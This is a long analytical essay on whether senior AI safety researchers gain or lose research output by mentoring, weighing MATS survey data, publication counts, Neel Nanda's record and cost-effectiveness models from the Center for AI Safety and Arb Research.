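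Several mentors described projects that would not otherwise have happened. One wrote that a project on benchmarks for interpretability was getting done because of MATS. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said he had made progress on research ideas that he thought important but "didn't have time for". These projects may benefit the field, but they don't make up for the time the mentor lost on her own first-choice project. Mentoring saves her time only when a mentee does something that she would have done herself.

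Mentors also get practice. On average, they reported being 18% better at mentoring than they would have been without that winter at MATS. One estimated that the programme had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months, and planned to take two or three interns the next summer instead of the one or two they might otherwise have taken. This mentor thought the experience was worth more than the research the mentees produced. The practice is worth little to someone who doesn't intend to mentor again, and it is worth less to a researcher who has already supervised 50 people than to a newer mentor.

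Some mentors hire their mentees. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, reported that an earlier MATS cohort had brought a researcher to her agenda. MATS argues that a mentor can watch a possible colleague work for up to six and a half months, including the extension, before making an offer. That is a far better test than an interview, and it could save considerable time for a team leader who was going to recruit anyway. It is less clear how often mentors hire their mentees. When mentees in the winter cohort reported that funding had become a bigger obstacle, MATS suggested this might be partly because fewer mentors had hired their mentees straight afterwards than in the previous summer.

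Finally, the mentor gets an assistant without having to raise the money. *To Apply or Not to Apply* found that the lead researcher on a grant proposal spent an average of 116 hours writing it, and some proposals aren't funded. A professor who would otherwise write a proposal to pay for a junior researcher may therefore save more hours by joining a programme like MATS than she spends on mentoring, at least if she needs the junior for only three months. A researcher at a large AI company doesn't write grant proposals, so she doesn't save this time.

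### A worked example

Suppose the researcher with the free day takes two mentees for ten weeks. She gives each the mean of three contact hours a week, which comes to 60 hours. She also spends 15 hours choosing them, 20 planning their projects and reading drafts on her own, and 5 on evaluations and references. The total is 100 hours, or ten a week. The contact hours come from a survey, and the other figures are guesses.

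If her displacement rate is one half, she loses 50 hours of concentrated research. At 20 such hours a week, that is two and a half weeks of work, so a ten-week project will take her twelve and a half weeks.

The result is sensitive to both assumptions. The table shows how much research she loses at different displacement rates, measured in weeks of her usual research time. It covers someone who does 20 hours of research a week and someone with the average research time at a private or a public university in the older survey.

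| Displacement rate | Research hours lost | Weeks, at 20 hours a week | Weeks, at 14.5 hours a week | Weeks, at 10.7 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | 1.25 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 6.9 | 9.3 |

Someone with few hours for research loses more weeks of it from the same amount of mentoring, because each lost hour is a larger share of her research time. At a displacement rate of one, 10.7 hours of mentoring a week would take up nearly all her research time for the ten weeks.

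The work a mentor gets back from her mentees can change her net loss of research time as much as the displacement rate does. Suppose she spends 100 hours mentoring two people, and half of those hours would otherwise have gone to research. She loses 50 hours of research, but only 30 if one mentee builds a tool that her own project needed and that would have taken her 20 hours. If the other mentee stays for a six-month extension and she gives an hour a week, she spends 26 more hours mentoring and loses 13 more hours of research at the same rate.

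## How much research comes from an hour of mentoring

The mentor in that example loses roughly 30 to 60 hours of her own research to two mentees. Whether the field comes out ahead depends on what the mentees produce because of her, which can be written as a ratio:

output per mentor hour = (mentees' output with her − mentees' output without her) / mentor hours

The number of hours spent mentoring is uncertain, but the resulting research is even harder to measure. Papers are the easiest output to count, but counting them gives a minor result the same weight as the start of a new line of research. If a mentee gets a job in the field, an employer thought well of them, but that employer might otherwise have hired someone just as good. The research a mentee does over a whole career could matter far more than either, but nobody can observe it for years.

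MATS has tried several measures of how well fellows do, but the measures barely correlate with one another. Each fellow writes a research plan during the programme, and reviewers grade it. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared the grades with mentors' ratings in three cohorts and found correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking. The correlations between the grades and later publications were all between −0.04 and 0.08. Either the reviewers look for something that mentors and journals don't, or the grades are mostly noise.

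Nobody can observe what mentees would have produced without their mentor. Programmes choose people who were likely to do well anyway, so a mentor who picked talented people and then ignored them would still have an impressive list of mentees' papers.

### Mentor hours per paper

In early 2026 MATS reported that its 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers, or about a third of a paper each. By August it reported over 630 fellows and 215 papers, which is still about a third.

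In winter 2023–24, fellows received a median of two contact hours a week and a mean of three. Over ten weeks that comes to 20 to 30 hours per fellow, or 60 to 90 hours per paper if three fellows work on each. The 90-hour figure is the better starting point because it includes the extra time that a few generous mentors gave, but it still needs four corrections.

About 75% of fellows now stay for an extension of at least six months. If the mentor gives each of them an hour a week for 26 weeks, extensions add about 20 hours of mentoring per fellow, averaged over the whole cohort. This estimate is probably too high for older cohorts. After winter 2023–24, for example, MATS admitted 36 of the 63 fellows to an extension of about 16 weeks.

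Selection, planning, drafts and references took another 20 hours per mentee in the worked example above.

Some meetings are shared, too. Suppose that fellows spend half of their contact hours in pairs.

Finally, MATS counts every paper that a fellow co-authored, including those where people outside the programme did much of the work. If outsiders did a quarter of the total work on the 150 papers, the fellows and their mentors produced the equivalent of about 112.

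| Correction | Mentor hours per fellow | Mentor hours per paper |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten weeks of contact hours) | 30 | 90 |
| Add extensions | 50 | 150 |
| Add selection, planning and reading | 70 | 210 |
| Allow for meetings in pairs | 58 | 170 |
| Allow for outside authors | 58 | 230 |

Only the first row comes from MATS's figures, and the rest depend on guesses that a reader may want to change. If half of the 230 hours would otherwise have gone to direct research, the mentor gives up 115 research hours per paper. That is nearly six weeks for someone who does 20 hours of research a week. A senior researcher would probably struggle to finish a good empirical paper alone in six weeks, so mentoring looks like the faster way to produce papers, though the papers may not be as good as her own.

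The estimate may also be too high, because many of the papers haven't appeared yet. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that only 12 of the 87 fellows in one recent cohort had published anything by May 2026, about six months after the programme. In four groups of fellows from the previous two years, 113 of 148 had published, and the median fellow had between one and three papers. If those fellows average two papers each, and two fellows share each paper, they produced about one paper per fellow, or under 80 mentor hours per paper on the table's assumptions. But some of those papers came later, from work with other colleagues, and the mentor contributed little to them. The true figure could easily be anywhere between 80 and 230 hours per paper.

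### What mentors expected of their mentees

Asking mentors is a quicker way to judge the output. MATS asked mentors in the winter 2023–24 cohort what each mentee would be likely to achieve within a year "if they wanted to". Of the 56 mentees assessed, mentors thought 43 (77%) could write a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 (41%) could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team, and 9 (16%) could found a new AI safety research organisation.

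The question was about what the mentees were able to do, so a mentor could be right about a mentee who took a laboratory job straight away and never wrote the paper. The nearest available check on how many did publish is not encouraging. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* covers 51 fellows who seem to have finished with that cohort or its extension. By May 2026, more than two years later, 33 of them (65%) had published something. That counts any publication and any author position, so the share with a first-author paper at a top conference must be lower, and the share who managed it within a year lower still. MATS lists fellows under the last cohort they attended, so the 51 leave out anyone who returned for a later one, and those people may have published more than average.

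An alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 looks better for the mentors. Seven of the ten respondents from that cohort reported a paper at a top conference, close to the forecast of 77%. But the cohort had 63 people, and MATS warns that respondents tend to be the successful alumni. Among all 43 respondents whose last cohort was between summer 2023 and the extension after summer 2024, 20 (47%) reported such a paper.

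We can't use the survey to test the forecast about jobs, because its table and summary are inconsistent about where alumni work. The forecast about founders is easier to believe, since around 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an AI safety start-up.

There are other reasons to discount the forecasts. After an earlier report, a reader told MATS that mentors' enthusiasm for their mentees probably involved some grade inflation. One mentor replied that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified, so not every mentor was generous. Mentors also tend to form one overall opinion of a mentee. MATS found that a single factor explains 60 to 70% of the variation in the four ratings they give, which cover things as different as technical skill and knowledge of AI safety. The forecasts about papers, jobs and new organisations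 may similarly all come from one favourable impression.

### Selection and teaching

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 mentees on arrival what they would most likely have been doing without the programme. Without it, 24% said they would have done alignment research without a mentor, 13% alignment research with a mentor, 21% work at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% classes.

A mentor adds least to the work of people who would otherwise have had another mentor. Seven of the eight people in this position were students, who presumably had supervisors at their universities. The engineer, however, would otherwise have stayed at a software company and done none of that winter's alignment research.

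These answers allow another correction to the estimate. Suppose the people with another mentor would have written just as many papers, those without one half as many, and everyone else none. Then

0.13 × 1 + 0.24 × ½ = 0.25

of the papers would have appeared anyway, and the cost rises from 230 mentor hours per paper to about 310 per additional paper. Alumni gave a broadly similar answer in MATS's 2024 impact survey, where 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" covers a lot of ground, though, and people who have just had a good experience may well exaggerate its importance.

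The same reasoning applies to jobs. If a fellow takes 58 mentor hours and 80% of fellows end up working in the field, mentors spend about 72 hours for each fellow who does. If the 37% who would have done alignment research anyway would also have found a job in it, mentors spend about 115 hours for each additional person in the field. These figures leave out fellows who would have moved into alignment a year or two later, and anyone who would have got the job in their place.

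When MATS asked one mentor about their biggest counterfactual impact, the mentor guessed that without them two fewer people would have done a fellowship that winter. Those two might not have been the mentor's own mentees, since at least one mentee had an offer from another mentor. On this view, a mentor mainly adds places. The right comparison for a new mentor with two mentees is then between the programme with two more people in it and the programme with those two left on the waiting list, which is a poor measure of how well she teaches.

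Mentors seem to teach something. Mentees rated their own research taste at the start and end of the ten weeks, and the average rose by 1.35 points out of ten. On this scale, someone at 5 can tell when they are stuck, and someone at 8 can usually find and pursue a fruitful direction alone. Mentees also reported similar gains in technical skill (1.53) and somewhat larger ones in knowledge of the field (1.93). But there was no comparison group, and anyone who spends ten weeks on full-time research among good colleagues will probably improve. Some mentees rated themselves lower at the end, and MATS thinks this may be because they had learned how much they didn't know.

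When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV and a reference help an employer find a good researcher sooner, but they don't make the researcher better.

The mentor is only one of several influences on a mentee's research. In the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, 38% of mentees said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme, and half of the rest chose the company of their peers. In an earlier cohort, 61% said at least half of the value came from their mentor. Research managers contribute too, and the median mentee thought theirs had helped them get 10% more done. Crediting a paper entirely to the senior researcher's hours therefore overstates what those hours produced.

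Fellows' applications predict rather little about how well they do. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used test scores, education and reviewers' assessments to predict mentors' ratings in three cohorts, and accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation. Programming test scores were a good guide to who got in, but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. This is only weak evidence that fellows' success depends on mentors as well as selection. Everyone admitted had already passed a demanding selection process, and small differences between strong candidates are hard to detect. The remaining variation could come from the mentor, the project, luck or talent that doesn't show on a form.

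A better test would compare the last applicants a programme admitted with the first ones it rejected. These two groups should be nearly equal in ability, so a difference in their later careers would mostly come from the programme. MATS could do this with records it already has, without asking any mentor to accept a fellow they didn't choose. Neither MATS nor any similar programme appears to have published such a comparison. The result would apply only to borderline applicants, and it would measure the effect of the whole programme rather than an hour of mentoring.

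### Neel Nanda's record

Nanda is the clearest case of a senior researcher who mentors on a large scale. In August 2025 he reported that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised over 30 MATS papers, along with 15 papers at top conferences. That is at least 0.6 MATS papers per mentee, nearly twice the programme's average. According to his MATS stream page, *Neel Nanda*, he has now had around 60 fellows and has spent "far too much time" on them.

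He also seems to spend fewer hours on each paper. His mentees work in pairs, and he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours over twelve weeks. Nearly all the pairs in recent cohorts have written a paper. An hour a week during a six-month extension would bring the total to 44 hours. If selection, messages and drafts double that, he spends about 90 hours on a paper, compared with 170 for the average MATS mentor before the allowance for outside authors. The doubling is a guess, and the true figure could be higher because doubling may not cover his five-week trial, though some of the trial time also produces papers. In one round he helped eight to ten people who didn't reach the main programme to write up their trial projects.

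80,000 Hours reports that seven of Nanda's first 50 or so mentees work at frontier AI companies and several others are in important government or regulatory roles. Nanda has said that two of his mentees lead research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

In the same interview he said he does it because he finds managing and supervising people "really fun", whereas he thinks many researchers do it grudgingly, and because he believes he can have much more impact by making 10 to 20 other researchers better. But he attributed most of his own success to luck, including having joined mechanistic interpretability when it was tiny. He said people in a small, fast-growing field can become among the most experienced very quickly, for reasons that have little to do with how good they are.

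His luck is a good reason to be careful about generalising from his record. A mentor in a new area has plenty of tractable questions to hand out, and a pair of newcomers can answer many of them in twelve weeks. Someone who works on the mathematical theory of alignment might supervise just as well, but their mentees might produce far fewer papers. His reputation also attracts applicants who could have found another good supervisor, so he may have caused a smaller share of their output than a less famous mentor would.

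He also selects applicants in an unusual way, and perhaps unusually well. He decides mainly by watching them do research over several weeks, which few mentors have time to organise. His choices differ considerably from those of MATS's central scoring system. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 23 applicants linked to his process for summer 2026. The central score would have rejected 14 of them, but mentors still ranked eight of those 14, perhaps through Nanda's own process. It isn't known whether he sees something the score doesn't capture, or whether he could have picked equally good people by using the score.

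There is some evidence, however, that he does more than select talented mentees. In the summer 2025 cohort, five of his eight mentees had very little experience of interpretability, and he says that some had made notable contributions by halfway through. Even talented people would be unlikely to do that within six weeks on their own.

Alex Turner, another MATS mentor, works on a smaller scale. He runs a stream called Team Shard with Alex Cloud and meets each fellow for about 45 minutes a week. Nanda spends the same meeting time per mentee, but he meets them in pairs, so each gets twice as long with him. Turner's fellows also have a weekly team lunch and occasional meetings with Cloud. They helped to pioneer steering vectors, a way of changing a language model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its internal activity. Another project became a spotlight paper at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main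 machine learning conferences. Cloud was one of Turner's fellows and became a co-mentor in the next round. Turner lists these successes to attract applicants and doesn't say how many fellows he has had, so readers can't calculate a success rate from them.

### What the next mentee adds

A mentor's output per hour usually falls at some point as she adds mentees. She takes the best applicant first, so the fifth will probably be weaker. She also gives away her best project ideas first, and a new mentee may take time from those she already has. Nanda had ten mentees in winter 2023–24, when the average mentor had about three. Even if he produces more papers per hour than other mentors, it doesn't follow that they should take on more people.

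Output per hour of mentoring may rise with the second or third mentee before it falls, because some of a mentor's work, such as writing a list of projects or reading a stack of applications, takes the same time for one mentee as for four. Mentees who share a codebase can also answer one another's questions.

Suppose a mentor spends 40 hours on this fixed work and 40 on each mentee. She expects 0.5 papers from her strongest mentee and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 from the next three.

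| Mentees | Total hours | Expected papers | Average hours per paper | Hours per paper for the last mentee added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.5 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 120 | 0.9 | 133 | 100 |
| 3 | 160 | 1.2 | 133 | 133 |
| 4 | 200 | 1.4 | 143 | 200 |

If a senior researcher spends 200 hours on her fourth mentee for each resulting paper, and could write a comparable paper herself in 150, she should have stopped at three mentees. She may take a fifth anyway if she looks only at her average hours per paper, which is still lower with four mentees than with one.

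MATS seems to expect diminishing returns from giving a mentor more fellows. In winter 2023–24 it allocated its limited places according to what it thought one more fellow would be worth to each mentor. MATS says it might give an experienced mentor four fellows before giving a less experienced one any, but that a new mentor's first fellow might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. It made these judgements in advance and has not published results that would show whether they were right.

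The available evidence weakly suggests the opposite. According to MATS, mentors' average ratings of fellows have stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten in four cohorts since 2024, although the programme has grown. If growth had forced MATS to accept much weaker people, the ratings might have fallen. But MATS has added mentors as well as fellows, so the ratings are weak evidence about what happens when one mentor takes more people. Mentors may also rate their mentees against one another, which would keep the average the same even if the quality of their work changed. MATS could test the effect of taking more mentees more directly by comparing publications per fellow for mentors with two mentees and mentors with eight, though it would have to account for giving more places to mentors it already thinks are good.

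A programme can change the point at which output falls. MATS argues that research managers will let mentors take on more fellows if it has the money to pay for them. But the managers freed only four hours for the median mentor, far less time than one more fellow would take.

### When a few mentees matter most

All these averages may be misleading if a handful of people produce most of the value. MATS believes they do and gives this as a reason for its difficult application process. A MATS team member discussing the summer 2023 cohort thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows were responsible for most of the cohort's impact.

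Citations give some support to this. In early 2026 MATS reported about 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 of its papers had at least 37 citations each and none of the others had more than 37. If there were exactly 150 papers, the other 113 could have had at most 113 × 37 = 4,181 citations combined. The top 37 papers, a quarter of the total, must then have had at least 3,200, or 43%. Their real share is probably a good deal higher, because this calculation gives every other paper the maximum. Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, not how much it reduces the risk from AI, but at least the count isn't MATS's own.

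Mentees' output is even more uneven when it includes the organisations they found. Hobbhahn, who asked in 2022 how senior people should divide their time, is a MATS alumnus who co-founded Apollo Research, which now employs its own researchers. Including him greatly changes his cohort's average output.

This makes it hard for a mentor to learn from experience whether mentoring is a good use of her time. Suppose one mentee in 20 turns out to be exceptional. A mentor who takes two a year for five years has a 40% chance of getting at least one, so among equally good mentors, most would get none and might reasonably conclude that they were wasting their time. With 60 mentees, Nanda could expect three exceptional ones.

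How a senior researcher should divide her hours between mentees depends on whether she can tell in advance who will be exceptional. If she can, she should take that person and spend most of her time on them. But applications predict so little that she may do better to start with several mentees, give each a little time, and after a few weeks shift her hours towards whoever is doing best. The others would get less time than they were promised, and one of them might be a slow starter who would have turned out to be exceptional.

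An exceptional mentee may also need her least. Someone good enough to start an organisation or a new line of research would often have done so without her, and in that case she can take the least credit for her most impressive mentees. But MATS quotes Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", though he credits the programme rather than any particular mentor's hours.

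## Whether new researchers multiply a senior researcher's effect

Hobbhahn's mentor at MATS was Evan Hubinger, and Apollo Research now employs people whom Hubinger may never have met. The multiplier argument rests on effects like this one. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues that one person, however hard she works, probably can't produce as much as ten people doing similar work. If she helps ten people into useful jobs, she is responsible for a fraction of what each achieves, and those fractions may add up to more than she would have achieved alone.

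BlueDot Impact's seven staff have reached more than 7,000 people with courses on AI safety, and nearly 1,000 of those people now work in the field full time. 80,000 Hours reasons that even if the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join, that amounts to nearly 100 careers. But the 10% is an assumption, and the 1,000 is hard to reconcile with McAleese's count of about 1,100 full-time staff in the whole field in 2025. One of the two counts must use a much broader definition of a job in AI safety.

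BlueDot teaches thousands of people from a shared curriculum. A mentor teaches two or three at a time, so her case depends on how much difference she makes to each. For one mentee, the argument needs four premises:

1. Without the mentor, the mentee would not have done comparable work.
2. The mentee becomes good enough for the work to matter.
3. The mentee stays in the field and works on useful problems.
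4. The field has a job for the mentee that someone equally good would not have filled.

All four conditions have to hold for the same mentee. If each holds for 60% of mentees, independently of the others, all four hold for about 13% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

### What the mentee would have done otherwise

Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* relies mainly on a 2023 survey for evidence that training programmes change careers. Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that her team was funding. She warns that some respondents came through organisations that do capacity-building work, and that a questionnaire from Coefficient Giving may have prompted people to think of its grantees.

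The survey is weaker evidence for mentoring by senior researchers. University groups got 82 mentions and 80,000 Hours got 66, while MATS got six and two training programmes connected with Redwood got seven. The answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new, so it would surely get more mentions today. Even so, student organisers and career advisers seem to have done much of the recruiting, and they needed little of senior researchers' time.

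Nanda's account of his own career, which Bergal also collected, fits this pattern. He joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge, had a careers call with 80,000 Hours, and came close to taking a job at the trading firm Jane Street. He then tried three AI safety internships in a year before joining Anthropic, where Chris Olah mentored him and he discovered that interpretability suited him. Olah may have had a large effect on how good Nanda became, but Nanda had already decided to try AI safety.

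Hobbhahn credits Apollo to the people who first nudged him towards AI safety, a personal grant, MATS, encouragement from Hubinger and others, and the funders who paid for its start. If it needed all of them, everyone involved can truthfully claim that Apollo would not exist without their help, so a total of the careers claimed by every mentor and programme will count the same people several times.

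### What kind of researcher the mentee becomes

In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one MATS mentor wrote that most projects at a recent poster session looked shallow. He thought this was partly because a finished project does more for scholars' careers than the careful thinking a mentor may want from them. He spent his own three-month internship with the researcher Owain Evans in 2017 sitting around and thinking about AI safety, and it produced only some blog posts. For his latest cohort, he chose people who seemed happy to do the same.

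Kidd answered a similar complaint by saying that many MATS mentors mainly want people who can carry out research, and that most of the technical mentors his critic admired think strategy and taste can be learned later, on the job. If so, a mentor with a backlog of experiments can expect her mentees to become useful quickly. A mentor whose work is mostly conceptual has more reason to doubt this, because twelve weeks of successful experiments are little evidence that someone can find a new question.

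### Whether the mentee ends up helping

A mentee can stay in AI and still do harm. One commenter on Kidd's post spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, recruit at workshops. The commenter's clearest effect was on a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left wanting to work on it. A few months later, the participant quit a job outside machine learning to work at OpenAI on capabilities, which means making models more powerful. The commenter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm, but thought recruiters should worry more about having the opposite effect to the one they intend, because they have so little control over what people do next.

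In 2023, MATS responded to the worry that its program would send people into capabilities research. It said most of its scholars were already studying machine learning or a related subject and would probably have worked in AI anyway. It also paid much less than an industry internship and required applicants to know the arguments about AI risk, partly to deter people who only wanted a career in AI. MATS estimated that one additional typical safety scholar was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy problems left and most capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation. On that estimate, a cohort could send a few people into capabilities and still do far more good than harm.

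The estimate was a guess, and MATS had an interest in it. Later figures come from staff comments. Kidd said about 2% of alumni were working on capabilities at frontier laboratories. Someone from MATS, replying to Bergal's essay, reported eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities, which would put the capabilities share at around 10% if most alumni work in one or the other. The second figure presumably includes jobs outside the frontier laboratories. Even at eight to one, training does net good unless one capabilities researcher does more harm than eight safety researchers do good.

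A harsher critic replied to Bergal that, loosely speaking, earlier efforts to recruit people who worried about AI led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the whole effort may have done more harm than good. Bergal answered that anyone who counts the laboratories against recruitment should also count in its favor the movement that now works on the risks, and that recruitment can't speed up AI much when so much other money is already going into it. Her answer seems right for a mentor deciding about one person today, who can at least ask whether that person is likely to leave for capabilities work.

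### Whether there is a job

The premise about jobs is probably the weakest for a typical fellow, since programmes may graduate 16 to 20 fellows for each new technical post. 80,000 Hours replies that the gap between an employer's best and second-best candidates is often large, so one more strong candidate can make a big difference. MATS replied in 2023 that three of its alumni had already started organisations or teams that hired other people. It also counted alumni who returned to universities or industry as successes if they did more relevant work or gained skills for a later move. These replies are good reasons to mentor someone who would be an employer's first choice or who might start an organisation, but weaker reasons to mentor the median fellow. A reader of Bergal's essay expects donations from Anthropic's staff to greatly increase the field's funding soon, which would make the premise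 hold for more people.

### The Center for AI Safety's model

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published models that combine these premises. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers students, and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* covers people already in machine learning. Both measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of 50 forty-hour weeks by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs.

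Everyone else's time counts for more or less than that. An hour from a professor counts as ten scientist hours, and an hour from an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one. Someone of twice the average ability produces two QARYs in a year. Work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in an AI system, counts ten times as much as adversarial robustness, and work that the Center considers of little relevance counts for nothing. Over a career of up to 60 years, the total is

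QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · k(t) dt

where s is the weight for the type of researcher, a is ability, h is the share of a full working year spent on research, r is relevance, p is productivity relative to the person's peak, d is the research discount (a year's delay makes research worth 20% less), and k is the probability of still working in AI.

The modellers calculate this total twice, for the career with the programme and the career without it, and take the difference. In their introductory example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each graduates in two years and has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would then work on adversarial robustness until year 60. With no discounts, that gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student. Without the programme, the students are assumed to do irrelevant research that produces no QARYs, so the programme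 gets credit for all 11.6, or 58 per million dollars.

The table gives results for some of the real and hypothetical programmes.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days for secondary school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
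| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Baseline: one scientist works on trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Baseline: one PhD student works on trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The modellers valued one scientist's year at 84 QARYs. They assumed that the scientist was ten times as able as the average and worked on a topic ten times as relevant, which gives 100, and discounts reduce this to 84. A reader who looked for the tenfold ability in the published code found ability set to one everywhere. The ability assumption determines how researchers compare with student groups, because a scientist of average ability would produce 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per million dollars, about the same as the summer course and far below the student group.

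The result for the social event is harder to believe. The first stage of the calculation implies about 300 attendees, counting anyone who stayed for more than five minutes, so 150 QARYs is half a research year per attendee. The modellers got this figure by assuming a very small change in what each attendee works on for years afterwards, a change that nobody observed. They call their inputs "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone". They also say that asking practitioners how relevant people's research will become is not a robust method, and recommend comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

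### What the model leaves out

The student model includes costs such as property, planning, stipends, advertising and paid hours spent running the programme, but not the time of the researchers who supervise the students. This omission matters most for the undergraduate stipends, which pay students to take up research opportunities and were the best value of the four student programmes.

The model's own numbers give a rough idea of how much it matters. Its first stage credits the stipends with 28 QARYs at 1.16 per student, which implies about 24 students. The final benefit of 17 QARYs is then about 0.7 per student. If the supervisor is the talented scientist from the baseline, whose year is worth 84, the benefit equals about 17 hours of her research:

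0.7 / 84 × 2,000 hours ≈ 17 hours.

If supervising a student takes more of her time than that, the field loses. A supervisor of average ability working on the same topic could spend about 170 hours before the field lost. A MATS fellow takes perhaps 58 mentor hours, which falls between the two limits. The field should also gain more from fellows than from undergraduates, because fellows are further along, but the stipends look like an excellent programme only if supervision takes almost no time or the supervisors are fairly ordinary researchers.

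### What AI Safety Camp pays for a new researcher

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* tracked 101 people from three of its camps. Of these, 21 had no relevant publications before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whom the camp had plausibly redirected. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents (17%) called the camp pivotal, but if none of the people who didn't answer would have said so, the rate is four in 249, or 1.6%.

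Arb settled on 5 to 10%. With about 100 participants a year and a proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000, the camp would spend between $6,000 and $60,000 per new researcher. Arb's middle estimates are $12,000 and $30,000. For comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports individual researchers, pays about $53,000 for a year of retraining and about $80,000 for a year of an existing researcher's work.

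Arb's figures also leave out the mentors' hours. Suppose mentors spend ten hours per participant, or 1,000 in all. That is 200 hours per researcher if the camp produces five researchers, and 100 if it produces ten. At $200 an hour, a modest rate for a senior researcher, the two middle estimates rise to about $52,000 and $50,000. The camp would still compare well with other ways of finding researchers, but would no longer look several times cheaper than a retraining grant.

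The assessors did not try to judge the quality of the new researchers' work, and they thought that producing researchers achieves little if the field is limited by funding. They also had ties to the camp, which commissioned the assessment. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclosed that Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, and the assessment presents one of those directors as the typical researcher the camp produces.

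### A break-even case

Suppose a senior researcher spends 100 hours mentoring one person, well above the MATS average. If half of that time would otherwise have gone to research, she gives up 50 of the 1,000 hours of research she does in a year, or 5%.

Suppose that the mentee then works in the field for 3.6 years, which is deliberately short. New researchers produce less than established ones, so count each of the first two years as 0.30 of an average researcher's year and the remaining time at 0.70:

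2 × 0.30 + 1.6 × 0.70 = 1.72 years.

A weight of 0.30 would be right if, for example, new researchers belonged to a less productive half of the field that wrote 15% of its papers. The unit is a year of an average researcher's output, measured roughly in papers, not a QARY. In the Center for AI Safety's model, a PhD student's year counts as a tenth of a scientist's. At that rate the mentee would produce at most 0.36 years of output, and a mentor responsible for a tenth of that would add less than she gave up, even if her own work were only average.

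With the more generous weights, a mentor who caused a tenth of the 1.72 years added 0.17 years of research. If her research hours are worth the same as an average researcher's, she gave up 0.05 years, much less than she added. If they are worth five times as much, she gave up 0.25 years, and the field lost research overall. She breaks even at 3.4 times.

| Share of the mentee's research that the mentor caused | Research years gained | Mentoring wins if her research hour is worth less than |
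|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.03 | 0.7 average hours |
| 5% | 0.09 | 1.7 average hours |
| 10% | 0.17 | 3.4 average hours |
| 25% | 0.43 | 8.6 average hours |

The share of a mentee's work that wouldn't have happened without the mentor is the least certain number here, and it can vary a lot between mentees. So a researcher who knows roughly how good she is should spend most of her effort asking what each applicant would do without her.

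Exceptional mentees increase the benefit of mentoring, though by less than one might expect. If one mentee in 20 is worth 20 average researchers, the expected output per mentee rises from 1.7 to 5.2 years, and the break-even point rises from 3.4 to about 10 average hours. But if exceptional mentees needed the senior researcher less, and she caused only 2% of their work, the break-even point would fall to under five.

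### Ideas that nobody else would have had

The case for direct research is strongest for the few people whose work others couldn't replace. 80,000 Hours itself thinks that the best people are far more productive than their peers, and that someone who could have an exceptional impact through direct work may help the field most that way. The Center for AI Safety's modellers thought that researchers' abilities might reasonably appear to vary by several orders of magnitude once their publication records are known. An hour from someone at the top of that range could easily be worth a hundred average hours, and mentoring would then not come out ahead in any row of the table.

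A good method can also multiply a senior researcher's effect, because it raises the productivity of everyone who uses it. Arb's assessors argue that the number of researchers is the only input to a field that can grow without limit, because each person's hours and productivity are limited. But if one new method made each of the field's 600 or so technical researchers 1% more productive for a year, it would add six research years, about 35 times what the mentor in the example gains from her mentee. To match mentoring, she would need a 3% chance of finding such a method in the 50 hours she gives up, or about one method every 21 months of research. Only a few researchers can expect to find methods that often.

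The modellers also warned that these differences are much harder to see in advance. A researcher deciding whether she is one of the few has to judge from a short record, in a young field where early arrivals had unusually good opportunities. She may also overrate the importance of the problem she is working on.

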